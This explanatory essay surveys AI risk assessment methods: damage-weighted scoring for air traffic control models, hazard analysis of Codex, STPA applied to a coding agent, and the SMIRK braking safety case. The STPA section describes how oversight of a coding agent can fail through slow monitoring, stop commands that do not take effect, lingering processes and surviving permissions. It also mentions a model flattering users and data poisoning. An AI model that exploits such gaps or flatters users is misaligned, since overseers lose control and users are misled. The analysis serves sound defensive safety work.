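Controllers also judged how well 200 model answers preserved the meaning of the instruction. Their ratings correlated more strongly with the geometric score (0.68) than with F1 (0.44). When controllers chose the safer of two answers, their choice had the higher geometric score 76% of the time and the higher F1 41% of the time. This comparison is weaker evidence, because the team had picked pairs in which the answer with the higher F1 had lost something critical.

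### What risk-aware fine-tuning changed

In ordinary fine-tuning, an error in any word of the correct answer counts equally. The team's risk-aware version gives greater weight to errors in safety-critical words, so a wrong altitude changes the model more than a wrong greeting. These were the results for Qwen3-8B, a small open model:

| Training | F1 | Geometric score | Instructions fully recovered |
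|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.308 | 0.109 | 8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.700 | 0.515 | 40% |
| Risk-aware fine-tuning | 0.772 | 0.686 | 58% |

The largest gain over ordinary fine-tuning was in headings, where the share recovered rose from 21% to 68%. But the risk-aware model went through the training data three times and the ordinary one twice, so some of the gain may come from longer training. Giving both models the same number of passes would separate the effect of risk-aware training from that of longer training. The risk-aware model still did not fully recover four in ten instructions.

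The second test concerns readbacks, in which a pilot repeats an instruction so that the controller can catch mistakes. The model classifies each of 1,000 readbacks as correct or incorrect and rates how dangerous any error is. After risk-aware fine-tuning, three small models chose the right risk level 91% to 94% of the time, compared with 24% to 38% before. But one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, underrated dangerous errors more often, with the rate rising from 3.1% to 8.0%, which accuracy alone does not show. The untuned model had probably been rating too many readbacks as dangerous.

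The benchmark provides the damage weights that Schwerdtner and colleagues left open, but it lacks their scenario likelihoods. In the second test, 70% of the readbacks contain a consequential error, a rate far too high for real traffic. If one readback in 100 were wrong and a model misjudged 5% of the wrong readbacks and 5% of the correct ones, 10,000 readbacks would produce 95 true alarms and 495 false ones. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* therefore describes its results as diagnostic and warns against treating them as evidence that a model is ready for use.

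Both tests also use written transcripts instead of radio recordings. The team had tried recordings in an earlier study of ground traffic at Singapore's Changi Airport, *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026). In that study, GPT-4o-mini's damage-weighted score fell from 0.45 on clean transcripts to 0.07 on transcripts from a speech recogniser. A risk estimate for such a system in use would have to include imperfect transcripts as a scenario, and probably a common one.

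### When experts disagree about damage

The weight of a condition was 0.95 in the Changi study and 0.50 in the later benchmark. The 0.95 figure came from five tower controllers in Beijing who rated instructions to aircraft on the ground. Missing a condition in such an instruction can send an aircraft onto a runway in use, which probably explains part of the difference.

The 40 controllers in the later survey also disagreed. When asked about a readback that drops a condition, 50% called the risk high, 37.5% critical, 7.5% extreme and 5% low. The benchmark uses the most common answer. Ratings also varied with the wording of the question. The controllers gave heading an average of 7.2 when they rated types of information and 8.2 when they rated a specific heading error.

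These disagreements had little effect on the ranking of the models. When the team gave every detail the same weight, GPT-5.4's score fell only from 0.541 to 0.530 and the order of the eight models stayed the same. The controllers' ratings therefore contributed little to the result. Removing the requirement for conditions had a much larger effect, raising GPT-5.4's score to 0.713.

The choice of ε helps determine how severely a miss is penalised, and it deserves more attention than the team gave it. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* reports that varying ε across four orders of magnitude left the scores unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. In the Air Malta example, raising ε from 0.00001 to 0.001 would raise the score for the missed frequency from 0.15 to 0.32. The controllers favoured a more than proportional penalty for serious misses, but the survey did not cover how large it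 should be.

An assessor can handle such disputes by repeating the calculation with the lowest and highest plausible weights. If one model has the lower expected damage every time, the dispute does not affect the choice between models, but it may still affect whether the better model is safe enough to use. In the driving example, model A's expected damage is 0.0105 if the damage factor for fog is 2, and 0.0595 if the factor is 100.

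Experts can also judge a system's performance as a whole. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), instructors grade AI agents on a regulator-certified course for trainee controllers. The instructors may disagree too, but nobody has to decide in advance how many wrong frequencies are as bad as one wrong altitude.

### Scenarios missing from the list

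The weights in the formula add up to 1, so a scenario that nobody listed has a weight of zero. Suppose that 0.5% of driving takes place in low sun on a wet road, which the developers overlooked, and that model A errs on 40% of images there, with ten times the usual damage. Its true expected damage is then

0.995 × 0.0145 + 0.005 × 0.40 × 10 = 0.034,

more than twice the figure that the developers calculated.

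Schwerdtner and colleagues' method makes it easy to add a scenario later, but discovering which scenarios are missing still takes work. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026), which proposes a protocol for checking how well tests cover driving conditions, notes that recent work on safety assurance looks at coverage, exposure and completeness instead of a single average. This helps as long as someone can say what complete coverage would include.

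Developers can also allow for what they have not tested. Let u be the share of inputs that match no listed scenario, and D the damage of the worst possible error. The expected damage is then at most

(1 − u)ρ + uD.

For model A, with u at 0.5% and D at 10, the limit is 0.064, over four times the original estimate. This figure is pessimistic because it assumes that the model gets every unlisted case wrong, but it shows that a small amount of untested driving could matter more than all the driving the developers tested. Operators can estimate u by monitoring the inputs, though this will miss relation shifts.

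The list of damages can also be incomplete. An OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users caused harm in ordinary conversations, which any list of scenarios would have included. A scenario-weighted score would have revealed the problem only if its damage function had included flattery as a harm.

### The likelihood of an attack

Schwerdtner and colleagues treat an attack as another weighted scenario. They describe a city with regular fog and rain and a 0.1% chance that someone has tampered with a street sign using a transfer attack, which is an attack developed on a different model. This lets a developer compare attacks and bad weather on one scale. For crude attacks that strangers try all the time, past frequency may be a reasonable guide to how likely they are.

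Frequency is a poor guide to the risk from a targeted attack. Fog will be about as common next year whichever model the car uses, but an attacker can respond to the choice of model. An attacker who faces model B can wait for fog, just as one can wait for night to get past the pedestrian detector, so the 5% weight no longer applies. An attack that only specialists could carry out can also become common within days once someone publishes a tool for it.

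Small changes in the assumed likelihood can reverse a decision. Suppose model C is a version of model A that its developers have trained to resist attacks. It errs on 1.5% of ordinary images in both kinds of weather, so its expected damage without attacks is 0.02175, compared with 0.0145 for A. Attacks succeed 80% of the time against A and 20% against C, and each success does damage of 10. If a share q of images contains an attack, the expected damage is

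A: (1 − q) × 0.0145 + q × 8

C: (1 − q) × 0.02175 + q × 2.

A does less damage than C when q is 0.1% (0.022 against 0.024) but more when q is 0.2% (0.030 against 0.026). Nobody can estimate the frequency of a new kind of attack precisely enough to tell 0.1% from 0.2%.

The calculation also uses the same q for both models. If attackers lose interest in a model that they can rarely fool, q will be lower for C than for A. Schwerdtner and colleagues let the form of an attack depend on the model, but they give the attack the same weight in the sum for every model.

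It is therefore better to keep attacks out of the weighted sum and report separately how much damage a specified attacker could do and how much effort it would take. *RMF* (2024), a framework for measuring the security of machine learning in autonomous vehicles, takes this approach. It found that no single value could represent the attacker's effort, so users have to interpret four. FRAME's published success rates are also useful here, because researchers can measure how often an attempted attack works, even though they can't measure how many people will try one.

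A buyer can then calculate how common attacks would have to be to change the decision. The decision changes from model A to model C when attacks affect more than about 0.12% of images, or one in 830. The rate is very probably lower for a family car on ordinary streets, so A would be the better choice. A company that uses driverless vans to carry cash would have good reason to choose C.

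## Hazard analysis of a code-writing model

A weighted risk score covers only the scenarios on its list, and hazard analysis is the established way to draw up such a list. Safety engineers ask which conditions could lead to harm, what would trigger them, how bad the harm would be and what could prevent it. OpenAI did this for Codex, a language model it had trained further on public code to write programs. Programmers could use Codex directly or through the assistant GitHub Copilot. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) summarised the analysis, and *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) explained the method.

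### Severity, likelihood and the risk index

The method comes from MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety. Analysts give each hazard a severity category and a likelihood level, then look up the pair in a table to see what they must do about it.

Khlaaf and colleagues kept the likelihood levels but rewrote the severity categories, because the usual definitions do not cover the harm that text can do. They defined four kinds of loss:

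- direct harm, such as injury, psychological suffering, damage to property or the denial of an important service
- incitement, manipulation or radicalisation
- discriminatory harm
- consequential error, where the output leads people or institutions to misjudge something that affects someone's quality of life

A wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating does not count as a loss.

A hazard is catastrophic (category 1) if it can cause death, permanent total disability or direct harm. It is critical (2) if it can put several people in hospital or cause consequential error for many, major (3) if it can injure or mislead a few, and minor (4) if the harm does not last. These definitions need rewording because direct harm includes abusive text that makes someone suffer, so an analyst who applied them literally would put an insulting reply in the same category as a death.

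The likelihood levels run from frequent (A) to improbable (E). Engineers usually estimate them from what they know about a system's limits and past failures, but nobody knew Codex's limits, so the team tested its abilities first. Codex could keep track of two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. It failed the tasks that required several processes to run at once without interfering with each other. It did best on problems that fitted into a single function. Changing one word of a request could make a correct answer wrong.

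The number and letter together form the hazard risk index:

| Likelihood | 1 Catastrophic | 2 Critical | 3 Major | 4 Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Acceptable with review |
| B Probable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| C Occasional | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable |
| D Remote | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review | Acceptable |
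| E Improbable | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable |

If a risk is rated unacceptable, the organisation must stop operating the system and fix the problem immediately. Senior managers decide whether to accept a risk rated undesirable.

### Insecure code and a trusting user

Codex produces buggy code when the code it is continuing already has a bug, even a subtle one that the programmer hasn't noticed. Khlaaf and colleagues classed this as an alignment hazard, a mismatch between what the model does and what its user wants. It can happen in routine use, when a programmer asks Copilot to help improve a codebase and the prompt includes the bug. The resulting product may have security holes that put its users' data at risk. This is a behavioural failure, since nobody has attacked the model, although it may help someone attack the product later.

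The team rated the hazard 2B (critical and probable), which is an unacceptable level of risk. "Critical" fits because a vulnerability in one product can affect many people. The published table gives no reason for "probable".

A bug in generated code does harm only if the programmer keeps it. The analysis treats overreliance as a separate hazard of system design, in which users trust the model so much that they miss problems they would have noticed when working by hand. The team called this "falling asleep at the wheel" and suggested highlighting generated code and adding a delay between suggestions so that users have time to read them.

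The controls for buggy code were to scan it with tools that look for known flaws, train the model not to make malicious suggestions, and document the model's limitations. Formal verification is a stronger check because it can rule out some kinds of flaw altogether, but the team wrote that it would not work on Python, JavaScript and the other languages that Codex mainly wrote.

With these controls, the rating fell to 2C. This moved the risk from unacceptable to undesirable, so managers could accept it and keep the service running. The decision therefore depended on one letter of the rating, but Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledged that how far each control reduces the index "is still an open question". They proposed checking the effect through adversarial testing and human evaluation.

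Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 suggestions contain a flaw and that programmers keep 80 of those. A scanner that catches 60% of the kept flaws leaves 32. If highlighting and delays also help programmers reject half of the 100 flaws, the scanner misses 20 of the other 50. Together, the controls reduce the share of suggestions that introduce a flaw from 8% to 2%. A developer who measured this rate would see the benefit, but the risk rating would stay at 2B because both rates fall within the example range for "probable" in MIL-STD-882E, which is one in a hundred to one in ten. The controls can also interfere with each other. If programmers relax because they know about the scanner and keep all 100 flaws, 40 get through.

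In another row, the team rated the danger that Codex would help a hostile group build a weapons system as 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because the model could do only narrow tasks. The team then changed the rating to 3E to account for limits on the number of requests and on certain kinds of generated code, which lowered the severity but not the likelihood. Such limits could make a weapon harder to build but no less deadly, so they should have affected the likelihood rather than the severity. The likelihood rating also has to be reassessed for every more capable model, as the team recognised when it asked for continuous evaluation.

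Khlaaf and colleagues recommend choosing controls that reduce the remaining risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable, which means weighing the safety gained against the cost. This again requires estimating how much each control reduces the risk.

### Why component failures and threat scores are not enough

In 2023, Khlaaf argued that people assessing any AI system should start from hazards. She began with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which AI researchers had borrowed from hardware engineering. An FMEA team lists a machine's parts, the ways each can fail and the effects of each failure. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the failures that could have caused it. Engineers developed both methods for parts that fail at random, for example because of radiation, and that have a measurable average time between failures.

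Software fails systematically. If two processes wrongly change the same variable at the same time, the fault has been there since someone wrote the program, and only a design change will remove it. In a learned model, the cause can also be in the data. A spare helps when a part fails at random, but if a pedestrian detector misses some wheelchair users, a second copy would miss the same ones.

Learned models do have measurable error rates, but the rate depends on the inputs as well as the model. The pedestrian detector did much worse in a city with more night images, although nothing in it had failed or worn out. A failure rate measured in one place is therefore a poor basis for an FMEA in another. Khlaaf still uses FMEA for hardware, as one part of a wider assessment.

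Security scores such as CVSS do not fill the gap, because they rate vulnerabilities, and a model can do harm without having one. Khlaaf also cites research that found such scores subjective. She similarly objects to AI developers using "red teaming" to mean probing a model for harmful answers, which she would call boundary or stress testing. In security, the term means a realistic attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to intruders.

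Khlaaf regards alignment with human values as a requirement, like any other statement of what a system should do. Showing that a system meets its requirements is not enough, because safety engineers also have to consider the harm it can do while meeting them.

How much harm a code-writing model can do depends on where and how people use it. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and have no general procedure for all vehicles. Khlaaf concludes that an assessor should first state the operational domain and then look for hazards within it.

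The conclusion follows for general-purpose models, where the same output can be harmless in one use and deadly in another. Her case against the component methods is weaker if someone uses FMEA only as a checklist, without failure rates. The checklist would still prompt useful questions about each part but tend to miss harm that arises from interactions between parts.

### The five domain categories

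Khlaaf adapted operational domains to AI by defining five new categories. Her example is a skin cancer classifier whose training data did not properly represent people with darker skin.

| Category | What the assessor states | Skin cancer example |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use, such as law or finance | Human health |
| Users and agents | Everyone involved, including people whom the data describe and people who check the output | End user |
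| Vector | The part of the system through which harm arises, from sensors to the interface | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | Traits such as age, disability or religion | Race |
| Assets | What the organisation could lose, such as data or money | Data |

The assessor goes through every category and considers the hazards that combinations of them could create. For the classifier, the result is a higher risk of missing a cancer in some patients, which Khlaaf rates 2B.

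This is a lot of work. Her lists contain 8 main kinds of user, 6 vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 assets, which gives

8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 6,384

combinations for a single application. Most need no more than a glance, but a team that has to consider them all will need a way to skip the irrelevant ones without skipping a hazard.

The AI categories also lack a separate place for the state of the surroundings, whereas domains for automated driving include conditions such as weather. An assessor could record night-time images, or a pandemic that changes what a fever means, under "input data", but nothing in the list prompts them to do so. Khlaaf invites organisations to add categories, and operating conditions should be the first addition.

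She requires a separate assessment for each intended use, because the same hazard can have different causes and consequences. Suppose a code-writing model produces flawed code often enough for a frequency rating of B. In a student's exercise, the harm might be minor, giving a risk rating of 4B, which is acceptable with review. In a small shop's booking system, the harm might be major, giving 3B, which is undesirable. In an insulin pump's software, it could be fatal, giving 1B, and nobody should use the model there without far stronger controls.

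### Too many uses and unknown likelihoods

Khlaaf argues that assessors need not begin with every conceivable use of a general-purpose model, just as aviation did not wait for a way to certify every possible vehicle. This responds to the objection that nobody could list all those uses, let alone assess them. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) similarly find it difficult to write precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent and consider narrow, task-specific agents more feasible to secure.

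This works for a hospital or bank that is introducing a model for one purpose. It helps less when a company sells access to anyone, because customers will invent new uses after the assessment. The company can forbid uses it hasn't assessed, but a ban has little effect unless someone enforces it. It can also divide the work with its customers. The developer would measure hazards that arise in many uses, such as flattery or insecure code, and each customer would judge how severe they are in its own setting. Without those measurements, a customer will have to guess at half of the index.

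The objection about likelihood is harder to answer. Khlaaf writes that determining the likelihood of a hazard is beyond the scope of her paper, although the risk index requires it. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, refused to rank the hazards of coding agents because they thought estimates based on public information would look quantitative without being so.

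An assessor who doesn't know a hazard's likelihood can still use the index to find what likelihood would be acceptable. A critical hazard is acceptable without a decision from senior managers only at level E, improbable. The developer therefore has to show that the harm is extremely rare, and if it cannot, the managers have to decide knowingly. But they still won't know whether the true level is D, at which they may accept the risk, or A, at which they must stop the system.

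### Safety and security as one analysis or two

Khlaaf counts a threat as a type of hazard, so in her view a safety analysis can often include the threat model. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, define safety and security much as she does, but want risk managers to name both explicitly as aims and use the expertise of both fields.

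Past data are a better guide to accidents than to attacks, as the likelihood letter for Codex shows. "Probable" is a reasonable rating for a programmer's accidental bug. But an outsider might deliberately plant flawed code in public repositories for the next model to learn. The likelihood that this succeeds depends on who tries and how well the developer filters its data, and past frequency is little help in estimating either.

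Qi and colleagues also show that the safety and security fields can each neglect the other's problems. US medical device manufacturers already had to manage safety risks, but the Food and Drug Administration still had to issue guidance in 2014 to get them to consider cybersecurity. Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022. In one technical report on a language model, Qi and colleagues found 299 uses of the word "safety" and five of "security", none of them in a discussion of attacks on AI.

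A security specialist who tests only against determined attackers might make the opposite mistake and discard a useful safeguard because they can get past it. Research on image classifiers found that a defence that fails against deliberate attacks may still make a model much more robust to ordinary noise. Likewise, training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests prevents some accidental harm even if a determined user can get around the training.

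Terminology can add to the confusion, because Chinese and Russian each use a single word for safety and security. When the United States considered helping other countries protect their nuclear weapons, it could share safety technology more easily than security technology, whose details might reveal weaknesses in its own arsenal. Negotiators on "AI safety" could similarly find they had agreed to different things.

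The two positions are compatible in principle, since Khlaaf also wants threat modelling within the larger assessment. But the medical device case favours Qi and colleagues in practice, because manufacturers had a safety process that could have included attacks, and regulators still had to tell them to consider cybersecurity. A sensible arrangement would keep all hazards in a single list, because insecure code harms the same people whether it was introduced accidentally or deliberately, but rate accidents and attacks separately. Safety engineers would estimate how often the accident happens, and security specialists how much effort the attack takes.

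### Unsafe control actions

Khlaaf also recommends methods for harm that arises from the interaction of parts, including safety cases and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, proposed the theory behind STPA in the early 2000s. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon explain in *From Silos to Systems* (2024) that FMEA and fault trees, which date from the 1940s, treat an accident as a chain of failures by parts or people. This became inadequate once machines contained a lot of software. Leveson instead treated safety as a problem of control, because an accident can happen even when every part works as designed.

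Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a coding agent that writes software for the AI company that built it. They modelled a generic company from public documents and assumed that it already had safeguards such as monitoring, code review and restricted access.

The analysts begin by listing unacceptable losses, such as losing control of the company's codebase, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows what each controller can direct and what feedback it receives. A safety and security team can stop the agent or replace its output. A software engineer can instruct the agent, change its permissions or stop it. The agent, in turn, changes the code. Each controller acts on a process model, its understanding of the current situation, which may be wrong.

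Next, the analysts take every control action and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA offers four possibilities:

- the controller does not take the action when it is needed
- the controller takes it when it is harmful
- the action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- the action stops too soon or lasts too long

Finally, they look for loss scenarios, which explain why the unsafe action might occur or why a correct action might fail. Carlucci and colleagues had a language model generate about 250 scenarios, checked them, and had another copy of the model group them into 35 types.

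This analysis treats insecure code as an unsafe action by the agent. The related hazard is that the company adds the agent's output to its software without effective independent checking. In one scenario, people come to over-trust the agent after a good run and stop examining what it produces. The safety constraints require someone to check the code before it goes in. If unchecked code gets in, the company must detect it and stop it from spreading. If that code has done harm, the company must trace everything that used it and restore a safe version. The Codex analysis lists only preventive controls for the same hazard.

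### What STPA found in language models and agents

Over-trust was already in the 2022 analysis, but the problem of delay was new. The safety team's command to stop an agent prevents harm only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time until harm.

The public documents that Carlucci and colleagues used mention a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. Suppose the staff need another 10 minutes to decide, and the agent's code goes live after 20. The monitor raises a correct alert, the staff make the right decision and their command works at once, but by then the faulty code has been in use for 20 minutes. An FMEA would miss this problem because no part failed. Testing the model would miss it too, because the delay is in the company's procedures.

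*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) also identifies wrong timing and wrong duration as especially difficult, since AI can act much faster than the people who control it. Fast monitoring would shorten the delay, as would holding back the agent's code until the monitor has finished, though programmers would then have to wait.

Other scenarios concern commands that never take effect. A stopped agent may leave processes running, or a permission that an engineer has withdrawn may survive in a stored login. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a software fault similarly blocked Claude's own stop command. STPA would have given an analyst a reason to ask, before the test, what happens if the stop command fails.

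Carlucci and colleagues also used a companion method for analysing how normal variations in people's work can combine to cause harm. They found that a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation together with the code may check whether the code fits the explanation instead of judging the code independently. Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time can do this, so a delay between suggestions, as proposed for Codex, would not necessarily help, but hiding the explanation until the reviewer has read the code might.

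Carlucci and colleagues worked from published descriptions and did not confirm that any of the problems occur in a real company. They also note that other analysts could draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They compared their findings with what model tests can reveal, but excluded FMEA and fault trees on theoretical grounds. To find out how much STPA adds, separate teams would have to apply the different methods to the same system and compare the hazards they find with later incidents.

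Doshi and colleagues used a version of STPA on a much smaller system, an agent that resolves calendar clashes. In their example, a user enters an appointment for the treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and sends the colleague an email that reveals the reason. No attacker is involved. The leak results from the agent reading the calendar and then sending an email, both of which it is supposed to do.

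The team identified the people affected, listed what they value and turned each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy, so the agent must not email private details without permission. Colleagues value prompt notice, so the agent must email everyone concerned after each change. The team then turned these requirements into rules that a program outside the model can enforce. For example, data marked private to someone else must never reach the tool that sends email.

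In a formal model of the system, an automatic checker quickly found leaks when there were no rules. With the rules in force, it found none among the sequences of actions it searched, and the agent could still move meetings and notify people. The guarantee depends on correct labels, because the rule will let the medical appointment through if the calendar marks it as public. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules in a working agent.

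Analysts have also begun to use language models to carry out STPA. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that the models were effective at working through a checklist of unsafe actions for an application that also ran on language models. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) points out that such a tool can itself cause harm, and applies STPA to one. The hazards included an unlogged request to the model, a report emailed with unresolved errors, and a doctored system description that steered the analysis. The last is an attack, which supports Khlaaf's view that a hazard analysis can include threats.

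STPA shows what to measure, although it does not provide the likelihoods required for the risk index. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that companies record the time between an alert and a response, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, the quality of a sample of reviews, and the number and age of exceptions to access rules. They recommend publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence, since the details could help an attacker. To measure how well reviewers catch insecure code, a company could plant known flaws in some of the agent's output and count how many they miss.

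## A safety case for a pedestrian-detection braking system

A hazard analysis lists dangers, controls and things to measure, but someone still has to decide whether the results are good enough. In a safety case, the developer writes down the reasoning for that decision so that others can check it. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) use a common definition of a safety case: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

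Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. To their knowledge, it was the first fully open safety case for a learned component in a driver-assistance system. Swedish research institutes and companies built SMIRK as a demonstration. It runs only in a driving simulator, and the team warns against using it in a real car.

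### Claims, evidence and assumptions

When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the object resembles the training data, and simple rules check that the detection is physically plausible. If the detection passes both checks, SMIRK brakes at full power.

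The safety case for this recognition component has four kinds of content:

- The top claim is that the component meets its safety requirements within the stated operational domain.
- The argument divides that claim into smaller ones, about the data or the testing for example, until each is small enough to support directly.
- The evidence consists of test results, inspection reports and records of decisions.
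- The assumptions are statements that the argument relies on without proving them, such as that the team analysed the hazards correctly.

Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York with six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces documents and part of the safety argument, and SMIRK's case has 34 documents in all. AMLAS covers only the learned component, so the rest of the car needs its own safety case.

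### From one requirement to measurable limits

SMIRK as a whole has one safety requirement, which is to brake if and only if the car is about to hit a pedestrian. In a workshop, the team identified two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the person may die, but the driver can still brake. SMIRK may also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. The result can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to prevent it.

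The team turned these hazards into two requirements for the learned component. It must identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports a possible collision within four seconds, and it must reject inputs that do not resemble the training data. The team then set numerical limits for the component. For example, within 80 m it must find pedestrians with 93% accuracy, make at most one false detection per 1,000 images and place each pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position. Within 50 m, it may miss at most 7% of pedestrians. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a car covers 78 m in four seconds, which fits the 80 m range.

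This step makes the requirement testable, but it is also the weakest part of the argument. The 93% figure comes from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues report that they checked it in a feasibility analysis and in system tests, but they do not derive it from an acceptable number of deaths or injuries. Hawkins and colleagues expect developers to take the acceptable level of risk from an existing system, a standard or the people affected. Without such a basis, a test can show that SMIRK stays within its limits but not that the limits are strict enough.

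### Data and training

AMLAS requires data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For SMIRK, relevant images show a road from the car's own camera position, and accurate ones have a box around each pedestrian that is at most 10% too large in any dimension. The team generated 4,928 pedestrian scenarios by having each of eight simulated people cross or walk along the road in 616 ways, with different speeds, angles and distances. Another 100 scenarios showed spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders.

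To count as complete, the dataset had to include every type of pedestrian in the operational domain. But the team based those types on the people available in the simulator, so the data were complete almost by definition. The eight pedestrian figures include no wheelchair users, all the children are boys, and all the road workers are men.

The team divided the data into three sets, with no person or object appearing in more than one. The training set contained two men and a woman in ordinary or business clothes, plus the cylinder. The developers used the second set for their own tests. They never saw the third set, which was used for verification and contained a woman in business clothes, a child, a male construction worker, the cube and the pyramid. Hawkins and colleagues explain that developers who can see the verification data may fix the particular failures in it without fixing the general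 problem.

The developers trained a standard detector, YOLOv5, and set a confidence threshold for reporting a pedestrian. At that threshold, it made one false detection per 1,000 images on data held back from training. On their second set, which included unfamiliar cones and spheres, it made 4.2 per 1,000 within 80 m. The road, weather and camera were the same, so the new objects alone had pushed the detector well over its limit.

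### Verification results

A company other than the one that led development tested the finished model on the third set, which contained 208,884 images. In the table, "filter" means the second network, which rejects unfamiliar inputs.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
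| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The first row makes the detector look worse than it is because Borg and colleagues divided by all the images, including about 5,900 that showed no pedestrian. Even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. The last row has a more serious problem, because the written requirement allows two or more misses in 1% of runs but the results table uses a limit of 3%. With the filter, SMIRK meets only the 3% limit.

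The detector had most difficulty with pedestrians who were partly outside the picture. It missed 16% of them without the filter and 22% with it. Children were hard to recognise at long range, where they cover only a few pixels. Of the 4,329 images in which SMIRK missed the child, 4,035 showed the child more than 80 m away, beyond the range that the requirements cover.

### The filter and the construction worker

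The filter is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It was trained on familiar images, so it should reconstruct those well and unfamiliar ones badly. For an image with pixel values xᵢ and a reconstruction with values x̂ᵢ, the error is

e = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)².

SMIRK rejects the object if e is greater than 0.004. The developers first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image, but the background swamped the object, so they switched to the area inside the detector's box. They also turned the filter off for objects closer than 10 m, where it was unreliable. SMIRK permanently ignores any object it has rejected.

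SMIRK needed the filter to meet its limit on false detections, and with it rejected every cube and pyramid. However, SMIRK doesn't brake for rejected inputs, so it misses any pedestrian the filter wrongly rejects. Within 80 m, the filter removed 307 false detections and added 2,762 misses, or about nine misses for each false detection removed. The ratio would be lower on a road with more objects, since only 40 of the 1,888 verification scenarios featured an object instead of a person.

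The extra misses were very unevenly distributed. Each figure appeared in about 67,600 images:

| Figure | Missed by detector alone | Missed with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Male construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |

Borg and colleagues label the middle row "males", but the construction worker was the only man in the verification data. The filter probably rejected him because nobody in the training data wore work clothes.

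The published figures also allow an estimate of how often SMIRK missed him at close range. With the filter, it missed pedestrians in 2,927 images within 50 m. The child accounts for 249 of these and the woman for at most 87, which leaves at least 2,591 for the worker. The three figures followed the same routes, so each should appear in about a third of the 87,012 images that show a pedestrian within 50 m, or 29,000. The miss rate for the worker is therefore about

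2,591 / 29,000 = 9%.

This is above the 7% limit, which SMIRK meets only on average. SMIRK is also required to recognise pedestrians whatever they look like. Borg and colleagues treated children as the most difficult group, showed that SMIRK stayed within the limits for them, and reported that it met all its requirements.

The misses also came in clusters. Two or more occurred in 2.3% of five-image runs, compared with the roughly 0.4% expected if misses were independent. SMIRK's rule of ignoring an object once it has rejected it would produce such clusters. They matter because a single missed image delays braking by a tenth of a second, while a long series can keep the car from braking at all.

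### Braking tests

In the deployment stage, the team tested the complete system in the simulator. The chosen distances, speeds, angles and pedestrian figures could be combined into 2,430 scenarios. The team selected 25 that together included every pair of values, such as "child" with "fast car", and added 13 scenarios with objects. It then repeated all 38 with small random changes.

SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the objects. The car still hit two pedestrians in the original 25 scenarios. One of them ran towards the car from 20 m away, and SMIRK slowed the car only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second. SMIRK passed that test because it had braked as required, although a real pedestrian might well have died.

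These tests help check that the parts work together, but there were too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if the 50 runs with pedestrians had been a random sample of real situations, 50 successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6%. Only four of the original 25 scenarios included the construction worker, so the tests could easily have missed the problem with the filter.

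### What the SMIRK case leaves out

The case covers input shift within a narrow simulated domain, including people and objects new to the detector. The domain is a straight rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line. It excludes night, fog, snow, groups of people and anyone sitting or lying on the road.

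The safety case also excludes deliberate attacks. Borg and colleagues followed ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise even when nothing in the car has malfunctioned. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but not attacks, so they write that "we do not discuss any security concerns in this paper". They give security a low priority and leave attacks on the model to later work. The filter may make an attack easier, because someone who can make a pedestrian look unfamiliar in a single image can stop SMIRK from braking for that person.

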